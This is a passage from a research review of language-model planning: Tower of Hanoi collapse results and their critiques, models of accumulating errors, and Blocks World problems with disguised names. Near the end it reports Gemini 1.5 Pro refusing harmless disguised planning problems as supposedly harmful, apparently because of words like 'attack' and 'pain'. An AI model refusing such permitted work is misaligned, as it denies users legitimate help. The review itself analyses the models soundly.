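These experiments weaken the argument that bad routes show a model lacks a cognitive map. They show that a model can store links without combining them until it is asked to, and the loops and invented connections in CogEval may have arisen when the models combined the links. This inference is indirect, because Qin and colleagues studied different models, and outside researchers cannot record the internal states of closed models such as GPT-4.

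The prompts also required hardly any search, because three people joined by two links form a single chain with no branches to choose between. By contrast, a map where every place has three onward connections has 81 possible four-step routes from the start. Success on these three-person prompts is therefore no evidence that a model can plan a long route, or even that it would store a 15-place map as accurately.

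In retrospective composition, a model looks for a route only when it is asked a question, and if it answers immediately, it has only a fixed number of layers in which to find one. Qin and colleagues suggest that larger models and written reasoning may both allow more computation for this search. Written reasoning could also change the map itself. Qin and colleagues did not test reasoning models, but the improvement that Kim and colleagues obtained from written search trees is consistent with the suggestion.

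Models may invent connections because they search poorly, but they may also assert relationships that their stored links do not support. Qin and colleagues found that models do not reliably answer "unknown" when the given facts do not settle the question. For example, if Alice is taller than Beth and Beth is shorter than Carol, nobody can tell whether Alice is taller than Carol. Mosaic experiments on larger maps could help separate these explanations by checking whether a model that gives a wrong route can still answer correctly about each link from the same internal states.

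## Tower of Hanoi: what the puzzle demands and how models score

Anyone who knows a short rule can write out the whole solution to the Tower of Hanoi without comparing alternatives, so the puzzle doesn't require search the way finding a route on an unfamiliar map does. This matters for interpreting a much-debated result from June 2025, when researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models solved small towers but failed completely on larger ones.

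### The rules and the recursion

The player must move the stack from peg A to peg C one disc at a time, using peg B as needed, and may not place a larger disc on a smaller one. With three discs, numbered from 1 (the smallest) to 3, the shortest solution takes seven moves. The table lists the discs on each peg from bottom to top.

| Move | Disc | From and to | Peg A | Peg B | Peg C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
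| Start | | | 3 2 1 | empty | empty |
| 1 | 1 | A to C | 3 2 | empty | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | A to B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | C to B | 3 | 2 1 | empty |
| 4 | 3 | A to C | empty | 2 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | B to A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | B to C | 1 | empty | 3 2 |
| 7 | 1 | A to C | empty | empty | 3 2 1 |

The first three moves take the two smaller discs to B, the fourth takes the largest to C, and the last three take the smaller discs to C. The same plan works for any number of discs. To move *n* discs from A to C, the player moves *n* − 1 discs to B, moves the largest to C, and then moves the *n* − 1 discs from B to C. Moving *n* − 1 discs is a smaller puzzle of the same kind, so the player applies the same plan to it, and so on down to a single disc. A procedure that applies itself to a smaller case is called recursive.

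The recursion also gives the minimum number of moves, *M*(*n*). The largest disc cannot move until all the others are together on one peg, because it needs nothing on top of it and an empty peg to land on. Getting the others out of the way takes at least *M*(*n* − 1) moves, and putting them back on top of the largest disc takes at least *M*(*n* − 1) more. With one move for the largest disc itself,

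*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1, and *M*(1) = 1.

Adding 1 to both sides gives *M*(*n*) + 1 = 2(*M*(*n* − 1) + 1). *M*(*n*) + 1 is therefore 2 for one disc and doubles with each extra disc, so *M*(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1. Five discs need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

A player can also find the shortest solution without recursion. Every odd-numbered move shifts the smallest disc, always in the same rotation. With an odd number of discs it goes from A to C to B and back to A, and with an even number it goes from A to B to C and back to A. On every even-numbered move, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc. A player who follows this rule needs to know where the discs are and whether the smallest disc moves next, but never has to look ahead. *Planning with Brain-inspired AI* (2020) argues for this reason that the puzzle is not a proper planning task. Each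 added disc roughly doubles the length of the solution without adding a new kind of decision.

### What psychologists use it for

A person who has never seen the puzzle does not know the rule, and psychologists have treated the puzzle as a measure of planning, working memory and inhibition. The player plans by working backwards from the goal. Disc 3 cannot reach C until disc 2 is on B, and disc 2 cannot reach B until disc 1 is on C. The player has to remember the later goals while carrying out the first. Psychologists call this list of goals a goal stack because the player adds new goals to the top and removes each one from the top after achieving it.

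Move 5 requires inhibition. The largest disc has just reached C, and the correct move puts disc 1 back on A, where it began. Moving disc 1 to C would look like progress, but it would keep disc 2 from going there, and the player would have to take disc 1 off again.

In 1975 Herbert Simon described several strategies that produce the same moves but make different demands on memory. A player can recall the sequence by rote, work from a goal stack, or follow the smallest disc's cycle around the pegs. A player can also look at the pegs, find the largest disc that is out of place and clear whatever blocks it, so that the pegs store much of the information. A perfect solution does not reveal which strategy produced it. This is a problem when testing people and a bigger one when testing language models, whose training data probably contains the solution many times.

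A ready-made rule is less useful in the Tower of London. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates how long a task language models can complete without a chain of thought, describes the standard version, which has three coloured balls and pegs that can hold three, two and one of them. Any ball can rest on any other, so the player is restricted by the space on the pegs. The balls can be arranged in 36 ways, and any two of these arrangements can serve as the start and the goal. The player therefore has to solve each problem afresh, and problems get harder as they require looking further ahead, up to seven moves in *Think Fast*.

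*Think Fast* includes 340 Tower of Hanoi puzzles. A model passes only if its first sequence of moves is legal and has the minimum length. The human times are estimates and range from 1.2 to 46.2 seconds. They come from a formula, based on earlier studies, that adds 2.5 seconds for each counter-intuitive move and 1.5 seconds for each peg whose goal is ambiguous.

### Three discs in 2023

Vazquez used three discs, the usual number in clinical assessments, and gave each of three GPT models three attempts. All of them found a seven-move solution every time, although an older version of GPT-3.5 broke a rule on one attempt. On the disguised version about filter platforms, which can be solved in five moves, GPT-4 still gave the standard seven-move solution.

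Vazquez then added a hint that this was not the Tower of Hanoi and that the usual algorithm would not give the best solution. With the hint, GPT-4 stopped repeating the familiar solution, but its new four-move answer broke platforms on every attempt. The puzzle takes at least five moves, because the two smaller platforms must each move out of the way and then move again, and the largest must move once. GPT-3.5 averaged about 16 moves with the hint, and the five programmers averaged six.

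The number of moves is an imperfect measure of planning here because the prompt set three goals at once (the most water, the cleanest water and the least energy), and the programmers put clean water ahead of saving energy. With only three attempts per model, the experiment also gives little evidence of how often each kind of error occurs.

### Apple's experiment with larger towers

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested much larger towers. They compared two reasoning models with closely related standard models, pairing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its extended thinking mode with the same model without it, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They collected 25 responses per model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per response. The revised paper leaves out towers of more than 12 discs because of concerns about the length of the answers.

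The model had to write the full list of moves, giving the disc, the starting peg and the destination for each. A simulator carried out the moves in order, checking that the pegs existed, that the starting peg was not empty, that the named disc was on top and that it did not land on a smaller disc. A single illegal move made the whole answer wrong, but any legal sequence that ended with the whole stack on the goal peg counted as correct, even if it was longer than necessary.

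The prompt included the rules and, as an example of the format, the seven-move solution for three discs. This example also showed how to start larger puzzles, because the shortest solution for more than three discs begins with the same seven moves if the number of discs is odd, and with B and C exchanged if it is even.

Shojaee and colleagues also used three other puzzles, and across all four they found three regimes. On small puzzles, the standard models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero.

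On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude with extended thinking was almost perfect at five discs. The reasoning models still solved more than half of the puzzles that needed about 100 moves, which is closest to seven discs (127 moves). Their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disc puzzles and none with nine. If the 18.2% comes from about 25 responses, the true rate could be between about 7% and 38%, so the exact size at which a model's accuracy collapses is uncertain. But success clearly fell from nearly perfect to zero within a few discs.

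### Less reasoning on harder puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues measured the length of the chain of thought in five reasoning models, counting OpenAI's o3-mini at its medium and high settings as two. The chains got longer as the puzzles grew, then got shorter near the size where a model's accuracy collapsed, usually while still well below the token limit. The drop in length was sharpest in o3-mini and milder in Claude.

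Shojaee and colleagues interpret the shrinking chain of thought as a limit on how reasoning effort scales. The required list of moves doubles with each added disc, so a chain of thought that gets shorter can't keep including every move, and at some size the model must have stopped working through them all. The measurement doesn't show whether it lost track or abbreviated a long, repetitive answer.

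The content of Claude's chains of thought also changed with the number of discs. Shojaee and colleagues extracted every candidate solution from them and ran it through the simulator. On small towers, Claude often found a correct solution early and then went on to consider wrong ones. With five to seven discs, later candidates were somewhat more accurate than earlier ones. With eight or more, almost no candidates were correct anywhere in the chain of thought.

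In a two-disc example, Claude found the three-move solution at once and then repeated it six times. The prompt may have caused some of this repetition. Claude remarked twice that the goal description seemed to leave out a disc, and the line it quoted lists only disc 1 on the goal peg.

### Where the first error comes

Models usually went wrong early in a long solution. With ten discs, the first error typically came after about 100 of the 1,023 moves. With eight discs, which take 255 moves, it came at around move 40 according to one passage of the appendix and around move 50 according to another. These early moves were not necessarily easy, but the models made their first mistake long before they could have reached their output limit.

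More surprisingly, Claude sometimes failed earlier on larger towers. It got more than 100 moves right with ten discs but failed before move 50 with 12. The shortest solution for 12 discs begins with the complete solution for ten. If Claude was following the shortest solution, it made its mistake with 12 discs on a stretch of moves that it had completed correctly with ten, so the moves themselves cannot have been harder. Either the larger number of discs disturbed its tracking of the puzzle, or the position of the first error depends heavily on chance.

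Averaged over all tower sizes, the reasoning models got further before their first error than their standard counterparts, but their results varied more. On the largest towers, where the accuracy of both kinds had collapsed, the standard models sometimes got further.

### An 11-move puzzle and a supplied algorithm

The number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With three pairs and a boat for two, the shortest solution takes 11 crossings. Claude could write out the 31 moves for the five-disc Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly, but it failed this puzzle, making its first error as early as the fourth crossing.

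Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles may be rare online, so the models may have seen few examples in training. They also point out that an 11-move puzzle has far fewer possible solutions to search than a 255-move one. But that comparison applies only if the models search in both cases. A model that can apply the Hanoi rule doesn't need to search, while River Crossing requires it to check every group on both banks after each crossing. Claude made errors in those checks even with two pairs. In one example, it rejected three safe sequences of moves because of violations that did not exist, then accepted a plan that did break the rules.

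Shojaee and colleagues also tested the models with the recursive algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi included in the prompt. They expected this to help, since following a method should take less work than inventing one. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at roughly the same number of disks. They conclude that the models have difficulty both finding a solution and carrying out logical steps.

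Claude's reasoning on the Tower of Hanoi fits that conclusion. In the two-disc example, it called the puzzle a classic with a well-known algorithm, stated the 2ⁿ − 1 formula and described the recursion without help. Supplying an algorithm a model already knows should change little. The failure therefore lies mainly in applying the method over hundreds of moves, which is a different weakness from being unable to choose actions by looking ahead.

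Supplying an algorithm also did not help with Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue pieces on a line have to swap places. However, that algorithm works by trying possible moves and backtracking when they fail, so the model still has to search. The result is therefore weaker evidence that models cannot follow prescribed steps.

The peer-reviewed version by Shojaee and colleagues adds a third pair of models, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. Critics dispute what the collapse means. One of them, Lawsen (2025), argues in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that it results mainly from the design of the experiment.

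### Results since the Apple paper

Small models can make errors well before the end of a solution. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a seven-disc attempt by Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, with its reasoning mode off. The model made 22 correct moves, then tried to put disc 5 on the smaller disc 3. The rotation rule would have prevented this, since every odd-numbered move should shift disc 1. The model continued with invalid moves and reported at move 63 that it had finished, although seven discs need at least 127 moves.

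Models do not seem to rely on memorised text for the early moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked for only the first part of a ten-disc solution and varied how many moves the model had to write. The discs had randomly shuffled labels, so a model could not copy a solution that named them in order of size. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, which the paper attributes to small random errors adding up. But shuffling the labels leaves the order of the pegs unchanged, so a model could still use a memorised rotation rule.

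*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent scores found for writing out whole solutions. It tested six models on nine puzzles, each at several levels of difficulty. As in the Apple study, a program checked every move and passed any legal sequence that reached the goal. A readable answer that broke a rule or missed the goal counted as a fail, and an unreadable or incomplete answer counted as a collapse.

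All six models passed the first two Hanoi levels, and the weaker ones began to fail at the third. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed the fourth, but GPT-5 Pro and the thinking modes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 and Qwen Plus did not.

The study's text does not give the number of discs at each level or the number of attempts, so these results cannot be compared directly with a collapse at eight discs. Both studies tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which allows a rough comparison. The model was almost perfect at five discs in Apple's experiment, so a level it failed in this study probably had more than five, though the prompts differed.

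GPT-5 Pro's failure is also hard to interpret because it had the best overall record of the six models, passing about 80% of all its tests, and kept solving logic puzzles at levels where the others had failed. DeepSeek V3.2 was much less reliable overall but got further on the Tower of Hanoi. Any incomplete answer counts as a collapse, so it is unclear from the scores whether a model that stopped early had lost track of the discs or had cut short a very long list.

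Models can solve far larger towers when the solution is split across many responses. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system of many model calls solved a 20-disc tower, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. No scores were found for newer models writing out a full solution in one response, so it is unknown how many discs the strongest current models can manage that way.

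## Why long Tower of Hanoi solutions fail

A model that does not produce the 255 moves for eight discs may have run short of space, made a slip in a long list of moves, lost track of where the discs were, or failed to work out the next move. Only the last is clearly a failure of planning. After Apple's paper appeared, several groups tried to find out which explanation was right. Critics also objected that some of Apple's other puzzles had no solution.

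### Limits on the length of an answer

Lawsen blamed the length of the required answer. The first version of the comment, most of which Lawsen credits to the language model Claude Opus, assumed that a model writes out its whole list of moves again after each new move. At ten tokens per move, a solution of *M* moves would then take

10(1 + 2 + … + *M*) = 5*M*(*M* + 1) tokens.

That comes to about 20,000 tokens for six discs and 81,000 for seven, so a model with Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens would run out of tokens near the puzzle size where it began to fail.

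Readers pointed out that the models do not write this way. They usually go straight to a single list, and Lawsen's revised version puts the cost of that at

*T*(*n*) ≈ 10(2ⁿ − 1) + *C*,

where *C* covers the overhead for set-up and formatting. The moves take about 2,550 tokens for eight discs, 10,230 for ten and 40,950 for 12. The list for 13 discs, at 81,910 tokens, is the first that does not fit. A hard limit therefore cannot explain a collapse at eight or nine discs, and Lawsen now argues that models stop before they need to. In a replication posted on Twitter, one model remarked that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer from getting too long.

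Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move comes much too early for the token limit to explain it. With eight discs, it comes around move 40 or 50, at most about 500 tokens into the list, and a list that only stopped early would contain no wrong move. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) found the same collapse on towers of up to eight discs. Their limit was 30,000 tokens, and no answer reached it.

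These replies rule out the token limit as an explanation, but not abbreviation in the chain of thought. A model that writes "and so on" in its reasoning still has to produce the full list of moves afterwards, without having worked out where each disc will be, so it could make an illegal move early on. Shojaee and colleagues measured shorter chains of thought on the largest towers, which is consistent with this.

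Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. The comment reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but gives no accuracy figures and acknowledges that there were too few trials for a proper statistical test. The result suggests that the models know the recursive method. It does not show whether they can carry it out, because the same few lines of code work for any number of discs and the computer makes the moves. Nor is it evidence of planning, since the program is a standard exercise that a model can recall. Shojaee and colleagues reject programs as a test for much the same reason, comparing the proposal to a student's complaint about doing integration by hand when software can give the answer.

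### River Crossing puzzles without a solution

Apple's clearest mistake was to include impossible versions of River Crossing, a puzzle in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and to count every answer to them as a failure. If the boat holds *k* people, *N* actor-agent pairs can cross only if *k* is at least 4 or *N* is at most 2*k* − 1. A three-person boat can therefore take at most five pairs across, but the original experiments also used it for six or more.

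Shojaee and colleagues now report only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They explain that larger groups need a four-person boat, which changes the structure of the puzzle. They maintain that their conclusion stands, because the models mostly failed on puzzles with three or more pairs, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, with ten attempts at each. The model had little trouble with two-person boat puzzles, which are solvable only up to three pairs, so the failure at three pairs does not seem common to all reasoning models of that year. It also reliably solved puzzles with a four-person boat and as many as 100 pairs.

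The 100-pair problem requires almost no planning, although Dellibarda Varela and colleagues present it as a highly complex task. The boat holds four, so two pairs can row over and one pair can row back, repeating this until everyone is across. Every actor is always beside their own agent, so the rule about rival agents never matters. The whole process takes 98 round trips and a final crossing, or 197 crossings in all, with no alternatives to compare.

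Gemini did worst with four or five pairs in a three-person boat. Five pairs need only 11 crossings, but very few sequences are safe. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain the difficulty by saying that larger groups have more solutions in the same boat, but by their own formula those groups have none. A better explanation is that the larger puzzles were easier because they used a four-person boat, which allows a simple routine. This also means that a reasoning model can write nearly 200 correct moves when they repeat in a simple enough way, so length alone does not cause failure.

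### Small errors that add up

If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, regardless of what came before, it gets *m* moves right in a row with probability *p*ᵐ.

| Discs | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% |

A model can thus be very reliable at each move and still fail nearly every large tower. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for the longest task a model completes at least half the time, which is ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps. This gives 69 moves at 99% accuracy per move and 693 at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the task ten times as long, but adds only about three discs to the Tower of Hanoi, because each disc doubles the number of moves.

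A constant error rate does not fit Apple's data, however. With ten discs, the first error typically came after about 100 moves, which suggests an error rate of about 1% per move. At that rate, the first error in failed eight-disc attempts would come after 79 moves on average, rather than 100, because the solution ends at move 255. The reported position is move 40 or 50, and with 12 discs Claude sometimes failed before move 50 as well. Accuracy also fell more steeply than a constant rate predicts. If Claude solved 95% of five-disc towers, it would solve 66% of eight-disc towers at the same error rate, but its accuracy collapsed at eight discs. The reported positions are rough, but the error rate evidently changes with the length of the solution, the size of the tower, or both.

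*A model of errors in transformers* also found that a constant, independent error rate fitted its data poorly, and proposes an alternative. At each step, the network gives a little weight to tokens that do not matter, and the resulting deviations add up as the text gets longer. The output stays correct until the total deviation crosses a threshold. Because the same trained weights process every token, the deviations tend to push in the same direction instead of cancelling out. The probability of *m* correct moves is then

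P(χ²_q < *q* / (*r m*²)),

where *r* is a noise level, *q* is roughly the number of ways in which the output can plausibly go wrong, and χ²_q is the sum of the squares of *q* independent standard normal variables.

Three reasoning models received a complete method for solving a ten-disc tower with shuffled labels. The model writes the move number in binary, and the position of the last 1 determines which disc to move. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary. The last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. Each disc always goes round the pegs in the same direction, so the method requires no search.

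For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best fit was *r* = 0.000075 and *q* = 3. The table compares the accuracy these values imply with the accuracy under a constant error rate, chosen so that both reach 50% at 130 moves.

| Moves | Deviations that add up | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | nearly 100% | 85% |
| 63 | 98% | 71% |
| 127 | 52% | 51% |
| 255 | 11% | 26% |

The first curve shows the same steep fall that Shojaee and colleagues found. According to the fitted values, accuracy falls to 50% at about 69 moves for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 37 for DeepSeek-R1.

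The fit does not settle why long solutions fail, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can match many smoothly falling curves. A model that increasingly lost track of the discs would produce a similar curve. A version of the formula that treats the deviations as independent fits about equally well, and the paper's main reason for choosing the other version is that its values of *q* are easier to interpret. The fitted values also depend on the prompt. DeepSeek-R1's values predict a success rate of about 0.2% at the 255 moves an eight-disc tower requires, but the model solved 18.2% of Apple's eight-disc towers. Because every tower in the experiment had ten discs, the results cannot show whether a larger tower makes the same early moves harder.

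An experiment on multiplication gives more direct support. Gemini 2.5 Flash was prompted to rewrite each number as a polynomial, which labels every digit with its place value and should make the right digits easier to find. With this prompt, Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. But the polynomial prompt also prescribes a different procedure, so the labels may not fully explain the result.

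Shojaee and colleagues tested a simpler version of the idea, that long lists fail because a model picks each token partly by chance. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes that chance, and it collapsed at eight discs, one disc earlier than with ordinary sampling. Random token choice is therefore not the main cause. Errors could still accumulate, because the most likely token can be wrong, and *A model of errors in transformers* places the errors before temperature has any effect. The test is also small, because repeated runs at temperature zero amount to little more than one attempt per tower.

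They also cite failures on short puzzles, such as River Crossing with 11 crossings and Checker Jumping with 24 moves. Small slips cannot explain these failures. If errors were independent, a model that solved only 5% of 11-crossing puzzles would be getting each crossing right just 76% of the time. An error rate that high suggests trouble with the rules or with choosing crossings. It does not show that the same trouble causes failures on the Tower of Hanoi, where each move is much easier to determine.

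### Carrying out a plan that someone else has made

Sinha and colleagues define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. To test execution alone, they gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't have to plan because the words and their order were given. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the turns apple, chair, apple should produce the totals 12, −18 and −6.

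Nearly all the models got the first turn right without any written reasoning. But even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, Qwen3-32B, had a more than 50% chance of making a mistake within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on, so the error rate was again not constant.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with totals of their own. After 100 turns of correct totals, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect. As the share of wrong totals rose, their accuracy fell. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It resembles how Gemma 2 27B drifted toward the wrong n-back task when its context contained its own wrong answers. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not self-condition, even when every earlier total was wrong.

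Self-conditioning is a poor explanation for the first wrong move in a Tower of Hanoi list, because until then the list contains no errors to imitate. Mistakes in the chain of thought could still influence that move. Self-conditioning is a better explanation for why a model fails to recover after a mistake.

Sinha and colleagues then gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, large standard models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not handle more than six words, while DeepSeek-R1 handled over 100. The last column below gives the per-step accuracy each result would imply if the error rate were constant.

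| Model (2025) | Steps in one answer | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

If GPT-5 were as reliable on the Tower of Hanoi as it was at adding numbers, it would solve about 90% of ten-disc towers. But a model can add numbers in any order or in groups, whereas each Hanoi move depends on where the last move left the discs. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the addition in their task is not inherently sequential. Their results still show that execution can fail when there is nothing to plan, and that models released within months of one another differed greatly in how well they executed.

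Sinha and colleagues apply this to Apple's experiment and argue that the models must have known the plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves. That is plausible, especially as the models could state the recursive method, but the correct moves don't prove it, because a model could also produce them from a memorised opening.

### Choosing a move from the middle of the puzzle

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve towers of three to ten discs in stages, to test whether shorter requests would help. Each prompt gave the current arrangement and asked for a fixed number of further moves, and the next prompt started from the result. The model still failed consistently from about eight discs, which suggests that the length of an answer or of the text before it is not the whole problem. The model made ten attempts at each size, so even if all ten failed, its true success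 rate could be as high as about 30%.

No single answer in this experiment was long, so output limits cannot explain the failures. The result also counts against the idea that errors build up over a long text, because each request started afresh. But it is compatible with slips at a constant rate. Eight discs take 255 moves however the experimenter divides them, so if the chance of getting each move right is *p*, the chance of getting them all right is still *p*²⁵⁵.

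Working in stages also makes the task harder. A model that writes the solution from the beginning can alternate between moving the smallest disc and moving another one, but a model that starts in the middle has to work out from the arrangement whether the smallest disc moves next and in which direction. A wrong choice may be legal and still lead away from the goal.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of the model take turns, with a shared memory of the moves. The pair began to struggle at only four discs. In most attempts, they made no illegal moves but went back and forth indefinitely.

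Su and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 more help by having them move one disc at a time through a program that blocked illegal moves and reported the new arrangement. The models did not have to remember where the discs were. Yet they failed on smaller towers than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they got caught in loops. With eight discs, when a model returned to an earlier arrangement, it repeated a continuation it had already tried in about 40% of cases.

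Su and colleagues also compared the models' choices with those of a perfect player and a random one. A player has three legal moves at each step, or two when all the discs are on one peg. With more discs, the models' choices became less like either player's and were strongly skewed toward some legal moves, often the wrong ones.

These loops are the strongest evidence in this dispute that models choose moves badly, because neither losing track of the discs nor making illegal moves can explain them. However, Su and colleagues let only standard models use the program and ran each one once per tower size. They tested reasoning models only on writing the complete solution. The models using the program could also see all their earlier moves, so the loops may come from self-conditioning, where a model that has already gone back and forth continues the pattern. Showing models only the current arrangement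 would test this. Working in small steps can succeed, since another system later solved a 20-disc tower by dividing the task among many model calls.

### Whether faultless execution is planning

Writing out 255 moves by a known rule does not require planning. Lawsen objects similarly, asking whether an evaluation can tell reasoning from typing. Shojaee and colleagues see execution as part of reasoning. They argue that a system unable to carry out a sequence of steps reliably is unlikely to write complex code or coordinate tools on harder problems.

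Their argument is a good reason to measure execution, but execution is still different from planning. In people, execution would fall partly under working memory, although a person taking the clinical test can see the discs. None of these experiments tested people, but someone who had to write out 255 moves without looking at the pegs would probably make mistakes too, and those mistakes alone would not show that the person could not plan.

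The collapse at eight discs is therefore weak evidence about planning. Gemini's trouble with five pairs in a three-person boat is better evidence, because the solution is short but hard to find. The Tower of Hanoi could test planning in a similar way if the discs had to go from one random arrangement to another. The familiar rule for moving a whole stack would not be enough, and with four discs no such problem needs more than 15 moves, so small errors would have little chance to add up.

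## Blocks World and planning problems with disguised names

In Blocks World, a player rearranges stacks of blocks, and each problem has its own starting arrangement and goal. Researchers can disguise a problem by replacing its names with unrelated words, which removes the familiar wording but leaves the logic unchanged. The standard models of 2023 and 2024 almost always failed these disguised problems. In the most recent large comparison, the best model solved only about 6% fewer problems with the disguise than without it.

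### States, actions and goals that interfere

A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, for example that block C is on block A and the hand is empty. An action has preconditions, which must be true before the player can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. To pick up a block, the player's hand must be empty, and the block must be on the table and clear (nothing is on top of it). Afterwards the player is holding the block, and those three facts are no longer true. The player can also put a block down, stack it on a clear block, or unstack it from the block below.

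Suppose C is on A, and B stands alone on the table. The goals are to have A on B and B on C. A player who tries to get A on B first puts C on the table and stacks A on B, but then has to take A off again to move B. Starting by stacking B on C is no better, because A, which belongs at the top, is then at the bottom of the pile. The shortest plan takes six actions.

| Action | Arrangement afterwards |
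|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | A and B on the table, C in the hand |
| Put down C | all three on the table |
| Pick up B | A and C on the table, B in the hand |
| Stack B on C | B on C, A on the table |
| Pick up A | B on C, A in the hand |
| Stack A on B | A on B, B on C |

To find this order, the player has to work out what each choice would block later. In the Tower of Hanoi, a known rule makes this unnecessary. Blocks World also has a rule, in which the player puts every block on the table and then builds the goal stacks from the bottom up, but the resulting plan can be longer than necessary. A test that accepts any valid plan therefore does not strictly require search, though finding the shortest plan usually does.

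### PlanBench and its disguise

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned Blocks World into a test for language models. The prompt gives the rules in ordinary English, usually with a solved example, and a program checks the model's plan action by action. The 600 problems have three to five blocks, and the shortest plan for each takes 2 to 16 actions.

GPT-4 found a valid plan for 206 of the problems. In one case, it took apart a stack it could have left alone, using six actions where four were enough, but the plan still counted as valid. Its success did not usually depend on such extra actions being allowed, since it solved 198 problems when the prompt asked for an optimal plan.

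PlanBench also tests whether a model can predict the state that results from a given starting state and list of actions, which doesn't require choosing any actions. GPT-4 did this correctly only 32% of the time, so much of its trouble with planning may have been in keeping track of the blocks. In another task, something unexpected happens partway through a plan, such as the block in the hand landing on another block, and the model has to make a new plan. GPT-4 found a valid one 48% of the time, more often than when it planned from the start, possibly because the remaining plan was shorter.

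The disguise comes from planning competitions. Drew McDermott introduced disguised problems there in 1998 to check that the competing programs did not rely on knowledge of particular domains. PlanBench has one version with misleading words and another with random strings of letters and digits. This is how the misleading version describes picking up a block:

| | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Action | pick up a block | attack object |
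| Must be true before | block is clear, block is on the table, hand is empty | province object, planet object, harmony |
| True afterwards | holding the block | pain object |
| False afterwards | block is clear, block is on the table, hand is empty | province object, planet object, harmony |

The disguised version of Blocks World renames "put down", "stack" and "unstack" as "succumb", "overcome" and "feast", and one object "craves" another instead of being on top of it. Both versions are equally hard for a classical planner, a program that searches systematically for a plan, because it doesn't use the meaning of the names.

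### From GPT-3 to o1

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3 solved only six of the 600 plain problems. The table shows how later models performed when given no solved example. The figures for models after GPT-4 come from *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024).

| Model | Plain | Misleading words | Random strings |
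|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59% | 0% | no score |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% | no score |
| o1-mini | 57% | 19% | 3.5% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% | 37% |

GPT-4 solved 26 disguised problems when given a solved example, compared with one without it. One failed plan, which may show how GPT-4 used the example, began with the example's four actions in the same order: feast, succumb, attack and overcome. These were also the right actions for the new problem, but GPT-4 applied them to the wrong objects. In Blocks World terms, it tried to pick up a block from the table when that block was on another block.

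When the example also showed the state before and after each action, GPT-4's score on the disguised problems doubled to 54 out of 600, while its score on the plain problems barely changed. Valmeekam and colleagues do not consider this a significant improvement, but a change that large is unlikely to be chance. Gemini 1.5 Pro has no score on the misleading version because it refused to answer, claiming that a response would be harmful. Words such as "attack" and "pain" may have triggered the refusal, in which case the model misunderstood the task rather than failing to plan.

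o1-preview, an early version of o1, was the first model to do well on disguised problems, but longer ones defeated it even with plain names. On 110 problems with six to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 actions, it succeeded only 24% of the time, mostly on those that needed fewer than 28. Slips at a constant rate cannot explain this drop. Even if all the original problems had needed only two actions, a success rate of 98% on them would imply a success rate of about 64% on 40-action plans.

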